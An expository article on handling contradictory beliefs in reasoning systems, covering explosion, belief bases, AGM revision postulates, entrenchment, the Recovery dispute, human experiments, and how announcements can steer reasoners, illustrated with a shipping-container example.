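# Handling contradictory beliefs in reasoning systems: revising at once, seeking evidence, or tolerating the contradiction

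## What a contradiction does to a reasoning system

Logic, philosophy and computer science all study how to handle contradictory beliefs. The problem concerns any reasoner, meaning a system that stores beliefs, draws conclusions from them and receives messages from outside, such as a person or a database with an inference program attached. A message is a sentence that may be true or false, and sooner or later one contradicts something the reasoner already believes. In classical logic, the logic that universities usually teach, a claim and its negation together imply every sentence in the language, which logicians call explosion.

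### The container example

A port keeps a small store of beliefs about a shipping container:

- p: the container was inspected
- p→q: if the container was inspected, it is safe
- r: the container arrived on Tuesday

The sentence q, "the container is safe", is not on the list, but p and p→q together imply it. The reasoner then receives the message ¬q, "the container is not safe". If it simply adds ¬q to the list, it can prove an unrelated sentence z, such as "the harbour master is a spy".

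| Line | Sentence | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | p | stored |
| 2 | p→q | stored |
| 3 | q | lines 1 and 2, by modus ponens ("if p then q; p; so q") |
| 4 | ¬q | the message |
| 5 | q or z | line 3, by addition |
| 6 | z | lines 4 and 5, by disjunctive syllogism |

The last two steps, addition and disjunctive syllogism, lead from the contradiction to an arbitrary conclusion. Addition lets a reasoner go from a sentence to that sentence "or" any other, because an "or" needs only one true side. Disjunctive syllogism is reasoning by elimination. If at least one of two sentences is true and the first is not, then the second is. Neither rule looks suspect by itself, and the proof works for any sentence z. With ¬z in place of z, the same steps prove that the harbour master is not a spy.

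According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), William of Soissons discovered the argument for explosion in the twelfth century, though it is now named after the twentieth-century logician C. I. Lewis. No ancient logician seems to have endorsed explosion, and it became standard only when logic turned mathematical in the late nineteenth century.

The same result also follows from the definition of validity. In classical logic, an argument is valid when no possible situation makes its premises true and its conclusion false. Johnston (2022) points out in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning* that an inconsistent set of sentences has no model, which means that no situation makes all of its members true. So no situation makes q and ¬q both true and z false, and the argument from q and ¬q to z is vacuously valid.

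Mathematicians do not accept proofs that derive an unrelated conclusion from a contradiction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* repeats an example of such a proof from the philosopher Mark Colyvan: the set of all sets that are not members of themselves both is and is not a member of itself; therefore the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, is true.

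It is unclear how much explosion should worry someone who runs a real reasoning system, since people hold contradictory beliefs without inferring everything from them. Johnston retells a story from the philosopher Tamar Gendler, who borrowed money at a conference because she had forgotten her wallet, and then looked for the wallet to put the money in. On a larger scale, physicists used Niels Bohr's theory of the atom without deriving whatever they liked about electrons, even though the theory contradicted itself. In the theory, an electron orbits without radiating energy, but Maxwell's equations, which were also part of the theory, require it to radiate.

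Explosion concerns what a set of sentences implies, so a reasoner that draws few conclusions may never encounter it. Programs that search systematically for proofs are more likely to. Many of them test whether z follows by adding ¬z to the store and looking for a contradiction. If q and ¬q are both derivable already, the program can find that contradiction without using ¬z and report that z follows. It can report that ¬z follows in the same way, since adding z to the store leaves q and ¬q derivable.

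### Belief sets and belief bases

An exact statement of the problem needs some notation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets out. For any set of sentences A, write Cn(A) for the set of all its logical consequences. The operator Cn obeys three conditions:

- A ⊆ Cn(A): every sentence in A follows from A.
- If A ⊆ B, then Cn(A) ⊆ Cn(B): new premises never cancel an old conclusion.
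- Cn(Cn(A)) = Cn(A): the consequences of the consequences contain nothing new.

Because of monotony, the middle condition, the port cannot remove the contradiction just by receiving more messages. Whatever it adds to its store, both q and ¬q still follow.

A belief set is a set of sentences K that contains all its logical consequences, so K = Cn(K). The port's belief set contains p, q and r, but also "p and r", "q or z", and infinitely many other sentences that no clerk has ever thought about. The philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted a belief set as everything that someone is committed to believing, which is much more than they actually believe. A belief base is the short list of sentences that the reasoner holds independently and from which it derives the others. The port's belief base is {p, p→q, r}.

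A base contains information that the belief set loses. The bases {p, p→q, r} and {p, q, r} generate the same belief set, because each implies everything the other does. But suppose the message were ¬p, meaning that the inspection never took place. A port with the first base gives up p and is left with ¬p, p→q and r. It no longer has a view on whether the container is safe, because its belief in q rested entirely on the inspection. A port with the second base also gives up p but keeps q, because it had recorded the container's safety as a separate fact (perhaps on the word of the shipper). The two ports held the same beliefs for different reasons, so the same message leaves them with different beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two observers of a parliamentary vote.

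The difference becomes much larger once there is a contradiction. A belief set contains all its own consequences, so by the proof above, one that contains both q and ¬q contains every sentence in the language. The same is true of a belief set that contains both r and ¬r, or any other contradiction, so there is exactly one inconsistent belief set.

Inconsistent bases, by contrast, can differ from one another. The bases {p, p→q, r, ¬q} and {p, p→q, r, ¬r} both imply every sentence, but the conflict in each is easy to locate. In the first, it lies between p, p→q and ¬q. Removing any one of these three restores consistency, and r is not involved. In the second, the conflict is between r and ¬r. Someone repairing a base can use this information, but it is missing from the inconsistent belief set, which holds r, ¬r and every other sentence on the same footing. A theory that works with belief sets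 therefore has to prevent the contradiction from forming, while a theory that works with bases can let it form and remove it afterwards.

Restoring consistency takes more than deleting the offending sentence. Strass (2025), in *Inconsistency Handling*, shows this with nearly the same sentences as the container example. A reasoner wants to remove q from the belief set Cn({p→q, p, q}). If it removes only q, then p and p→q still imply q, so it must also remove at least one of them, and logic does not determine which.

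### Why contradictions get in

Most stores of beliefs cannot keep contradictions out, most commonly because they draw on several sources, some of which make mistakes. A small store with one careful author may manage it. Kreinovich (2013), in *"Hidden" contradictions*, gives the case of a flight database in which one entry lists a plane's departure as 12:00 and another, because of a typing error, lists it as 12:01. In classical logic, any conclusion follows from that contradiction. The airline cannot shut the database down while someone investigates. Slater (2007), in *paraconsistent logic and computer science*, quotes the logician Arnon Avron, who points out that even if consistency is eventually restored, doing so reliably takes time, and the system has to keep answering questions in the meantime.

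*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates how common such conflicts are in a large and heavily edited store. The researchers drew 700 single facts at random from Wikipedia articles and ran a detection system called CLAIRE on them. It flagged 44 as possibly inconsistent with something else in Wikipedia, and the researchers confirmed 23 by hand, which gives an estimate of 3.3 per cent of all facts, plus or minus 1.7 points at 99 per cent confidence. The true figure may be higher, since CLAIRE can miss cases and the researchers checked only the facts it flagged. They also found that in FEVEROUS, a collection of claims for testing fact-checking programs, the verdict on 7.3 per cent of the claims labelled "supported" depended on which Wikipedia article the checker consulted.

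Rules with exceptions can also lead to contradictions, even when nobody has made a mistake. In Strass's example, a reasoner believes that all European swans are white, that the bird in the trap is a swan, that it comes from Sweden, and that Sweden is in Europe, but the bird turns out to be black. The port's rule that inspected containers are safe is a similar generalisation, which may hold for thousands of containers before an inspected one starts to leak.

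No general procedure can always determine whether a new message is consistent with the reasoner's stored beliefs, so the reasoner cannot rely on checking each message and admitting only what fits. For sentences as simple as those in the container example, a truth table settles whether the store is consistent, although the table doubles in length with each new basic sentence. For richer languages, with "all" and "some", a systematic search eventually finds any contradiction, but it may run forever if there is none. The computer scientist Don Perlis, in *Sources of, and exploiting, inconsistency*, raises a more basic objection to holding messages in a waiting area until they are safe to admit. The reasoner has to judge the message by its stored beliefs, but the message is also evidence about whether those beliefs are right. If it holds the message back and has not yet decided whether the old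 belief is mistaken, it has in effect put both in the waiting area. It also cannot keep every belief there permanently on the chance that a later message will conflict with it.

All these cases involve an error somewhere, so one might still hope that a perfectly careful reasoner would stay consistent. The preface paradox is a reason to doubt even that. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, imagines an author who makes a great many assertions in a book, s₁ to sₙ, and believes each one. The author has written books before, and readers have always found mistakes in them. So the author also believes, and writes in the preface, that this book contains a mistake too:

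¬(s₁ and s₂ and … and sₙ)

Each of these n+1 beliefs seems reasonable, yet they cannot all be true. This conflict also differs from the one at the port, because no single assertion in the book contradicts the preface and the author has no particular page to correct. The contradiction appears only when someone joins all the assertions into one conjunction.

Both halves are reasonable, because an author who is 99 per cent sure of each of 300 independent claims should put the chance that all 300 are right at about 5 per cent. A reasoner that stores probabilities can record these figures without contradiction, but one that stores plain sentences, as the port does, has to record both each claim and the preface as believed.

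Makinson tentatively answered that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the set of them is not. He saw that this had a "perhaps unwelcome" implication, that the author must change some of the beliefs to have a rational set. But dropping a well-researched claim at random would be silly, and dropping the preface would mean ignoring experience. Others have drawn the opposite conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paraconsistent logic uses the example to show that principles for changing beliefs must also work on inconsistent sets. Johnston holds that it is sometimes better to reason from an inconsistent set of beliefs than to force the whole set to be consistent. The paradox does not prove that a reasoner should tolerate every contradiction, such as two departure times for the same flight, but it does count against requiring every store of beliefs to be consistent.

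### Where a reasoner can intervene, and what a manipulator wants

If a reasoner can't keep contradictions out, it has to block the proof of z at some step. It can reject the message that ¬q, which removes the proof's fourth line. Or it can give up its stored belief in p or p→q, so that q no longer follows. AGM revision, the theory of belief change that Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, takes the second approach.

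The reasoner can also leave the sentences alone and change what it infers from them. If it reasons only from consistent parts of the store, no single part yields both q and ¬q, so the two premises that disjunctive syllogism needs are never available together. If it adopts a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything, it can keep both q and ¬q. Many such logics block the proof by rejecting disjunctive syllogism. The remaining option is to act outside the store. The port can avoid using either q or ¬q as a premise for now, send somebody to open the container, and decide afterwards.

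Each of these responses relies on something that another party may control: the messages, or the checks that the reasoner makes on them. Perlis includes deliberate deception among his nine everyday sources of inconsistency, alongside lapses of memory and smudged handwriting. It deserves separate treatment, because a typing error does not adapt to the reasoner's defences and a liar may. The manipulability of a reasoner is how far someone who controls its messages or its checks can achieve any of three aims:

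- to implant a belief, so that the reasoner accepts a sentence of the manipulator's choosing, such as "the container is safe" when it is not;
- to dislodge a belief, so that the reasoner gives up something it held, whether or not it comes to believe the opposite;
- to keep the reasoner undecided, so that it settles on neither q nor ¬q for as long as that suits the manipulator.

The third aim is easy to overlook because the reasoner never believes anything false. A competitor who wants the container to miss Thursday's ship only has to keep the port in doubt until Friday about whether the container is dangerous. Perlis notes that a reasoner may go indefinitely without fully accepting either the old belief or the new one.

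A defence against one of a manipulator's aims can also leave the system exposed to another. Suppose the port refuses every message that conflicts with its store. No message can then dislodge q. But a manipulator can still implant a false sentence on a subject where the port has no beliefs yet, and the port will then refuse any message that corrects it.

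## AGM revision: restoring consistency as each message arrives

In AGM revision, a reasoner that receives a message contradicting its beliefs accepts the message and gives up enough of those beliefs to restore consistency. Alchourrón and Makinson came to this problem by studying changes in legal codes, and Gärdenfors by studying conditional sentences. Programmers had also faced it, since updating a database means deciding which old entries to delete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the model the three published in 1985 still forms the core of the field.

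### Three operations and eight postulates

The theory works with belief sets, so K below always contains all its own consequences. The letters φ and ψ stand for any sentences, since p, q and r already describe the container. There are three operations:

- Expansion, K+φ, adds φ and removes nothing. In symbols, K+φ = Cn(K ∪ {φ}).
- Contraction, K÷φ, removes φ, together with enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply it.
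- Revision, K*φ, adds φ and removes whatever it must to keep the result consistent.

The Levi identity, named after Isaac Levi, builds revision out of the other two:

K*φ = (K÷¬φ)+φ

To accept "the container is not safe", the port first stops believing that it is safe (contraction) and then adds the message (expansion). Expansion is mechanical, so all the difficult choices are in the contraction.

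AGM lists postulates, or conditions that any acceptable revision operation should meet, rather than prescribing a single operation. The first six in the table are the basic postulates, and the last two are supplementary.

| Postulate | Formal statement | In plain words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closure | K*φ = Cn(K*φ) | The result is again a belief set. |
| Success | φ ∈ K*φ | The reasoner always believes the message. |
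| Inclusion | K*φ ⊆ K+φ | The reasoner ends up with nothing beyond what its old beliefs and the message jointly imply. |
| Vacuity | If ¬φ ∉ K, then K*φ = K+φ | If the message does not conflict with the old beliefs, the reasoner adds it and gives up nothing. |
| Consistency | If φ is consistent, so is K*φ | Only a self-contradictory message can leave the reasoner with contradictory beliefs. |
| Extensionality | If φ and ψ are logically equivalent, then K*φ = K*ψ | The wording of the message makes no difference. |
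| Superexpansion | K*(φ and ψ) ⊆ (K*φ)+ψ | Learning φ and ψ together gives the reasoner no belief that it would not get by revising by φ and then adding ψ. |
| Subexpansion | If ¬ψ ∉ K*φ, then (K*φ)+ψ ⊆ K*(φ and ψ) | If ψ fits with the result of revising by φ, learning both together gives the reasoner all of those beliefs. |

Suppose the port revises by "the container is not safe" and its new beliefs leave open whether the container came from Lisbon. The supplementary postulates require that revising by a single message containing both "not safe" and "from Lisbon" produce the same beliefs as revising by "not safe" and then adding "from Lisbon".

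The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Success the most controversial of the basic six, because a reasoner may find some statements too implausible to believe under any circumstances. Some later operators drop Success and may reject a message. Lin, in *Belief Revision Theory*, gives an apparent counterexample to Vacuity, which looks more harmless than Success. Someone believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. She learns that Verdi and Bizet were compatriots, so she drops her beliefs about those two and keeps the one about Satie. Then she learns that Verdi and Satie were compatriots. This is consistent with her current beliefs, since all three might be French, so Vacuity requires her to keep believing that Satie is French. But the two messages together imply only that the three were compatriots, and it doesn't seem irrational for her to start doubting that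 Satie was French. Lin allows that a defender of Vacuity might be able to explain the case away.

The AGM postulates also assume that a message φ carries no information beyond the truth of φ, as Friedman and Halpern show in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*. Real observations usually carry more. In their example, a trekker in Nepal who somehow observes that it is raining in Boston has also learned something about cable television in Nepal. A second assumption is that a sentence's truth value does not change over time. If the container was safe on Tuesday and began to leak on Wednesday, the port's old belief was true at the time, and the port should record a change in the world. Logicians call this updating, and it obeys different postulates. One way to stay within AGM is to put the date into the sentence, as in "the container was safe on Tuesday".

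### Three ways to revise at the port

The port holds the base {p, p→q, r} and hears ¬q. By the Levi identity, it must first contract by q. The AGM recipe starts from the largest subsets of the store that do not imply q, which logicians call remainders. A subset is "largest" here if the port cannot put back any further sentence from its store without implying q again. There are two:

{p, r} and {p→q, r}

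A selection function then picks the remainders most worth keeping, and the contracted store consists of the sentences they all share. This procedure is called partial meet contraction. In Lin's reconstruction of the reasoning behind it, the reasoner ideally keeps the single best remainder. If several are equally good, it could pick one arbitrarily, but a reasoner unwilling to do so can keep what the tied remainders have in common.

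Adding ¬q to the contracted store gives three possible results.

| Remainders picked | Revised base | What the port now believes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {p, r} | {p, r, ¬q} | The inspection took place, but the container is unsafe anyway, so the rule fails. |
| {p→q, r} | {p→q, r, ¬q} | The inspection never took place. |
| both | {r, ¬q} | Either the inspection record or the rule is wrong, and the port does not know which. |

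In the second result, the port gives up p and also derives ¬p from p→q and ¬q, so it now believes that its own inspection record is false. The port keeps r in all three results because r plays no part in the conflict. The postulates allow any of the three.

If the port contracts the whole belief set and not just the base, the choice is wider and the port may lose even r. The belief set contains r→q, "if the container arrived on Tuesday, it is safe", merely because it contains q. Since r and r→q together imply q, at least one remainder keeps r→q and loses r. If the port's selection function always picks every remainder, the port loses r and ends up believing only ¬q and its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this drastic operation, with K*φ = Cn({φ}) whenever φ conflicts with K, satisfies the AGM postulates.

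Logicians have proposed extra postulates to protect unrelated beliefs. The usual approach divides the belief set into parts that share no basic sentences and lets a message change only the parts it concerns. Here, one part is about p and q and another is about r. These postulates are compatible with AGM but do not follow from it.

### Entrenchment and spheres

Logic alone doesn't determine which beliefs the port gives up, so AGM theory usually uses an ordering to decide. The simplest version ranks the remainders, and the selection function picks those that rank at least as high as every other. If the ranking is transitive, the reasoner's responses to different messages relate to each other as the supplementary postulates require.

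A second version ranks individual sentences by how reluctant the reasoner should be to lose them. Gärdenfors called this epistemic entrenchment. He thought that beliefs with more explanatory power should be more entrenched, so that a reasoner normally gives up a single fact before it gives up a law of nature. With φ ≤ ψ for "φ is at most as entrenched as ψ", his five postulates are:

- Transitivity: if φ ≤ ψ and ψ ≤ χ, then φ ≤ χ.
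- Dominance: if φ implies ψ, then φ ≤ ψ, because a reasoner that gives up ψ has to give up φ as well.
- Conjunctiveness: "φ and ψ" is at least as entrenched as one of its two halves.
- Minimality: in a consistent belief set, the sentences at the bottom of the ordering are exactly those that the reasoner does not believe.
- Maximality: only logical truths are at the top.

Unless φ is a logical truth, contraction by φ keeps a belief ψ exactly when "φ or ψ" is more entrenched than φ. At the port, contraction by q keeps p if "q or p" is more entrenched than q. It keeps p→q if p→q is itself more entrenched than q, because "q or (p→q)" is equivalent to p→q. Together, "q or p" and p→q are equivalent to q, so by Conjunctiveness at least one of them is no more entrenched than q. The port therefore keeps at most one of p and p→q, as in the table, and it keeps r if "q or r" is more entrenched than q.

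Adam Grove's version (1988) ranks possible worlds. The three basic sentences p, q and r have eight combinations of truth values, and each combination is a possible world. The port's beliefs are all true in only one, where p, q and r are all true. Grove places that world at the centre of a system of concentric spheres, with less plausible worlds further out. To revise by φ, the reasoner moves outwards to the first sphere containing a world where φ is true, and believes whatever is true in all the φ-worlds of that sphere.

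The sentence ¬q is true in four of the eight worlds. If the nearest of these is the one where p and r hold, the port ends up with the beliefs in the first row of the table. If the nearest is the one where r holds and p does not, it ends up with those in the second row, and if these two worlds are equally near, with those in the third. If all four are equally near, the port loses r as well. The four worlds have 15 non-empty subsets, and AGM allows each of them as a response to this one message. Only three of the 15 keep r. Some of the others are also strange because they contain only one world. A reasoner that always settles on a single world has an opinion on every question its language can express, so a port with a richer language would end up with firm views on matters unrelated to the message, such as whether the harbour master is a spy.

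Representation theorems connect these constructions to the postulates. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that a revision operation satisfies the six basic postulates if and only if some selection function generates it through partial meet contraction and the Levi identity. It satisfies all eight if and only if the selection function comes from a transitive ranking of remainders. Later results showed that entrenchment orderings and Grove's spheres generate the same class of operations as transitive rankings.

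The theorems establish that the different descriptions are equivalent. They don't establish whether any description is correct, or which ordering a reasoner should have. Lin sees two philosophical uses for the theorems. First, a counterexample to one of the postulates is also a counterexample to partial meet contraction. Second, evidence for one description supports the others. The second use requires some initial evidence, for instance that critics have searched hard for counterexamples and found none.

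### When the beliefs are already inconsistent

The Consistency postulate ensures that a port that starts with consistent beliefs and receives only consistent messages never reaches an inconsistent belief set. But the port must accept every message under the Success postulate, so a self-contradictory one such as "the container is safe and not safe" would immediately make its beliefs inconsistent. A port may also inherit a store that someone else has let become inconsistent.

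There is only one inconsistent belief set, so any rule that uses only the belief set must produce the same repaired beliefs for a port that used to believe the container was safe as for one that used to believe it was dangerous.

An inconsistent base can still be repaired. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an operation on bases, consolidation, that removes enough sentences for the rest to stop implying a contradiction. The base {p, p→q, r, ¬q} has three largest consistent subsets:

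- {p, p→q, r}
- {p, r, ¬q}
- {p→q, r, ¬q}

Consolidation picks from these subsets the way contraction picks from remainders. The first subset omits the message, so consolidation can reject a message that revision would have to accept.

A reasoner with a belief base can also choose the order of the steps. Internal revision follows the Levi identity, so the port removes q and then adds ¬q. External revision adds ¬q first and then removes enough for q no longer to follow. In the container example both methods lead to the same three possible results, but in general they have different logical properties and neither is a special case of the other. The port believes neither q nor ¬q halfway through internal revision, but it believes both halfway through external revision, when a program that reasons classically should not answer questions. External revision is impossible for belief sets, because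 the intermediate state would be the one inconsistent belief set.

AGM's Consistency postulate requires the revised belief set K*φ to be consistent whenever φ is, even if K is inconsistent. Friedman and Halpern regard this as a defect. In their own framework, a reasoner ranks possible histories by plausibility, believes what is true in the most plausible ones, and responds to a message by ruling out the histories that conflict with it. If its beliefs are inconsistent, it considers all the remaining histories completely implausible. Ruling out more of them can't help, so it stays inconsistent whatever it learns. To become consistent, as AGM requires, it would have to rank some of those histories above others while still holding that all of them are completely implausible. Friedman and Halpern call these two requirements "somewhat inconsistent".

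A defender of AGM could reply that the reasoner recovers from a breakdown by returning to a backup ordering kept outside its beliefs. That would work, but the defender would be conceding the main point, because the repair would then use information that the belief set does not contain.

### The dispute over Recovery

Contraction has six basic postulates of its own. Five of them resemble postulates for revision. The sixth, Recovery, has no counterpart there, and it is the most debated postulate in the field:

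K ⊆ (K÷φ)+φ

If a reasoner removes a belief and later puts it back, every other belief lost in the removal must return too. The idea is that contraction should remove so little that putting the belief back restores the rest. This fits some cases well. For example, a woman who stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket, and then finds it there, seems to be back where she started.

The best-known counterexample to Recovery concerns Cleopatra. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A knowledgeable friend tells her that the book is a historical novel, so she stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Then a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. Recovery now requires her to believe again that Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter, although the novel was her only source for either.

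This happens because the reader's original belief set contains "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son". The set contains that sentence only because the reader believed Cleopatra had a son, and the sentence doesn't support the belief that Cleopatra had a child. A contraction that satisfies Recovery keeps the sentence, so as soon as the reader accepts that Cleopatra had a child, the belief that she had a son returns.

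The port can have the same problem. Suppose it gives up p to stop believing q, and later hears that the container is safe after all. If it works with the base, it has {p→q, r, q} and no opinion about whether the container was inspected. If it works with the belief set, Recovery has made it keep "if the container is safe, it was inspected", so it concludes that the inspection took place.

Logicians have found it hard to drop Recovery from the theory of belief sets without causing other problems. Even Core-retainment, a postulate that looks weaker, implies Recovery for belief sets. It lets a reasoner discard a belief only if that belief helped in some way to imply the sentence being removed. Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied severe withdrawal, an operation that avoids Recovery but links unrelated beliefs. If someone believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*,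 then under severe withdrawal either giving up the first belief makes her lose the second, or giving up the second makes her lose the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the search for a plausible contraction on belief sets without Recovery as still open. The problem is smaller for bases, since partial meet contraction on a base does not satisfy Recovery.

This dispute doesn't affect the outcome of revision, however. Recovery forces the port to keep sentences of the form "if q, then …" when it contracts by q, but those sentences all follow from ¬q once the port adds it. Recovery matters to a reasoner that stops believing something without adopting the opposite, for example while it waits for better evidence.

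### How people revise inconsistent beliefs

Psychologists have given many volunteers problems with the same form as the container example: a rule, a fact that triggers the rule, and news that the predicted result did not happen. Elio and Pelletier, in *Belief Change as Propositional Update*, set such problems to 120 students in the 1990s, half with abstract symbols and half with a story about ancient ruins and aliens. Across all conditions, only about 22 per cent of the choices kept the rule and reversed the fact, while about 38 per cent rejected the rule and kept the fact. The remaining 40 per cent rejected the rule and left the fact uncertain, which is a larger change than consistency requires. In later experiments with more complicated problems, the students did not follow any of four formal definitions of minimal change.

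*How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on the role of explanations in belief revision. The researchers gave each volunteer, recruited online, nine everyday scenarios. One scenario said that a drink containing sugar gives you energy, that this drink contains sugar, and that it does not give you energy. The researchers told the volunteers to treat the last piece of information as true, so the experiments assume the Success postulate.

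| Experiment | Participants | Task | Responses that the researchers counted as non-minimal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 62 | Explain the conflict in their own words | 416 of 499 (83 per cent) |
| 2 | 60 | Revise the statements after reading an explanation from a "trustworthy" source | 413 of 483 (86 per cent) |
| 3 | 60 | The same, with each general rule split into several specific ones | 317 of 472 (67 per cent) |

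In the first two experiments, Vasileiou and colleagues counted a response as non-minimal if it changed a rule and as minimal if it changed only a fact, because they held that a rule carries more information. They acknowledge that this isn't the classical notion of minimal change. Standard theories of base revision treat both changes as equally good. A volunteer who keeps "the drink contains sugar" and gives up the rule does what the port does in the first row of its table. The two experiments therefore don't conflict with AGM, but they are evidence against Gärdenfors's suggestion that rules should usually be more entrenched than facts, at least as a description of what people do with everyday rules.

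The explanations in the second experiment also favoured this outcome. All of them described circumstances in which the rule fails, such as a metabolic disorder that stops a sugary drink from providing energy, and none suggested that the fact was wrong.

The third experiment is a better test because the researchers counted changes. The new version of the drink scenario has separate statements about orange juice and cola, and about two people, Tom and Sarah. The volunteers learn that the orange juice did not give Tom energy, and changing one statement is enough to restore consistency. In scenarios of this kind, the simplest, they changed 2.14 statements on average. In a second kind, where one change was again enough, they changed 2.87, and in a third kind, which needed at most two, they changed 3.81.

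These volunteers changed more than logic required, but they had also read that people with metabolic disorders may get no energy from sugary drinks. If Tom has such a disorder, the cola probably won't give him energy either, so it makes sense to change both statements about him. The study counted altering a statement the same as discarding it, so a volunteer who added "unless he has a metabolic disorder" to both had made two changes. Some of the apparently excessive revision may therefore be a sensible response to the explanation. The third experiment can't show how much, because it had no condition without an explanation.

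There is less evidence on the postulates themselves. In *Do Humans Find Postulates of Belief Change Plausible?*, Baker (2022) surveyed people and found that their reasoning tended to agree with the postulates when they judged each postulate's premises and conclusion separately. This is weaker than accepting that the conclusion follows from the premises.

This probably doesn't refute minimal change as a norm. According to Lin, most theorists read AGM as an account of perfectly rational, idealised agents, and volunteers who fall short of an ideal don't show that it is wrong. Lin adds that someone still has to explain what the ideal implies for ordinary reasoners. It is also unclear whether AGM contains the norm. Rott's *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision* argues against the common view that belief revision theories rest on a principle of making the smallest change, or of giving up the least entrenched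 beliefs. The operation that discards everything except the message supports the objection about the smallest change, since it satisfies all eight postulates while making about the largest change possible.

The experiments suggest that the size of a change is a poor measure of its quality once the reasoner knows why the contradiction arose. Suppose the port hears that the container is unsafe because the inspectors overlooked a cracked valve. It then has reason to doubt every container with the same kind of valve that those inspectors passed. Correcting only the one entry would be a smaller change, but it would leave the other containers listed as safe.

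## Steering a reasoner that accepts every message

If the port follows the AGM postulates, anyone who wants it to believe that the container is not safe only has to tell it so. The Success postulate makes the port believe the message, and Consistency makes it stop believing the opposite. This works for any consistent sentence, any belief set and any entrenchment ordering, so a manipulator doesn't have to know what the port believes or make the message plausible.

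The manipulator can also choose what the port gives up. If the message is just ¬q, the port can doubt the inspection record, the rule or both, and entrenchment can protect one of them. If the message is "the container was inspected and is not safe", the port must believe all of it, so it keeps the record and drops the rule, however entrenched the rule is. If a message φ settles every basic sentence in the language, then K*φ = Cn(φ) for every K, because the revised beliefs must contain φ and φ leaves nothing else open.

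A manipulator can implant a belief without stating it. If the port trusts its rule more than its record, the message ¬q leads it to conclude that the inspection never took place. *Belief Manipulation Through Propositional Announcements* (Hunter, Schwarzentruber and Tsang, 2017) mentions earlier work showing that, with some revision operators, indirect statements alone can bring an agent to a target belief.

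Keeping the port undecided takes a little more care, because a plain message about q always settles q for the moment. The manipulator can announce ¬q, wait for someone to correct it, and announce ¬q again. Or they can announce "the container is not both inspected and safe". If the port considers a wrong record and an unsafe container equally plausible, then after that message it has no view on whether the container was inspected or whether it is safe.

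Defenders of AGM reply that the theory doesn't require a reasoner to believe every message. Freund and Lehmann (1994), in *Belief revision and rational inference*, list among its basic assumptions that the reasoner has some good reason to prefer the message to its old beliefs. They call the policy of giving the message precedence "obviously not the right one in every situation". On this reading, the postulates describe what follows once a reasoner has judged a message acceptable, and the port's mistake was to judge the lie acceptable.

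This is a fair reading of the theory, but it moves the security problem without solving it. A belief set doesn't record who sent a message or how often that source was right before, so the good reason to accept a message has to come from outside the belief set. Friedman and Halpern argue in *Belief Revision: A Critique* that postulates are not enough, and that a theory of belief change should also describe the scenario it applies to. Without that description, there is no way to tell whether AGM is the right theory for the port's situation.

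The port also has to accept or reject each message as a whole. If it accepts "the container was inspected and is not safe", it must believe both halves, even if the source knows a lot about leaks and nothing about inspections. And keeping out falsehoods does not stop a manipulator who can get what they want with the truth, which is easiest to see when several reasoners hear the same message.

### One announcement, several listeners

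Steering one reasoner takes no ingenuity. It becomes a puzzle when several reasoners hear one announcement and the announcer wants them to believe different things. Hunter and his co-authors call this the propositional announcement problem. There are n reasoners. Reasoner i has a belief set Kᵢ and a revision operator *ᵢ, and the announcer has a goal ψᵢ for it. The question is whether there is a single consistent sentence φ such that

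Kᵢ *ᵢ φ implies ψᵢ, for every i from 1 to n.

If the goals are compatible, the announcer can announce all of them together, so the problem is interesting only when the goals conflict. Its inventors had a benign use in mind, in which a controller that can only broadcast wants one robot to check a gate while another keeps patrolling. But they allow the announcement to be false, and the mathematics is the same whatever the announcer's motives.

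*How Hard to Tell?* (Eiter, Hunter and Schwarzentruber, 2021) gives the example of two agents herding sheep. One sheep has strayed, and the controller wants one agent to fetch it while the other corners the rest of the flock. The controller broadcasts "the flock must be cornered".

| | Herder 1 | Herder 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Believes at the start | If the flock must be cornered, there is a stray to retrieve. | If the flock must be cornered, there is no stray to retrieve. |
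| Controller's goal | There is a stray to retrieve. | There is no stray to retrieve, and the flock must be cornered. |
| Believes after the broadcast | The flock must be cornered, and there is a stray to retrieve. | The flock must be cornered, and there is no stray to retrieve. |

Eiter and colleagues work this example with one operator, but any AGM operator gives the same result. The message contradicts neither herder's beliefs, so by Vacuity each adds it and draws the obvious conclusion. A reasoner that questioned only messages that contradicted its beliefs would not question this one.

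The announcement can also be true. In another of their examples, a judge gives a proper account of the evidence in a trial. The prosecutor believes that the evidence, properly presented, shows guilt, and the accused believes that it shows innocence, so the judge's honest account moves their beliefs further apart. Two ports could diverge in the same way. One believes that inspected containers are safe, and the other believes that inspectors open only dangerous ones. When both correctly learn that inspectors opened the container, the first port releases it and the second quarantines it.

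Other announcements work by contradicting everybody at once, and then the details of the operator matter. The computer scientist Mukesh Dalal proposed an operator that measures the distance between two possible worlds by counting the basic sentences on which they differ. After a message φ, the reasoner believes whatever is true in the φ-worlds closest to its old beliefs. Suppose port A believes that the container is safe, arrived on Tuesday and came from Lisbon, while port B believes that all three are false. A manipulator wants to swap their opinions about safety, and announces:

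"Either it arrived on Tuesday from Lisbon and is not safe, or it is safe but did not arrive on Tuesday and did not come from Lisbon."

Each port accepts the alternative that requires it to change the fewest beliefs. Port A would have to change one belief to accept the first alternative and two to accept the second, so it concludes that the container is not safe. For port B the numbers are reversed, so it concludes that the container is safe.

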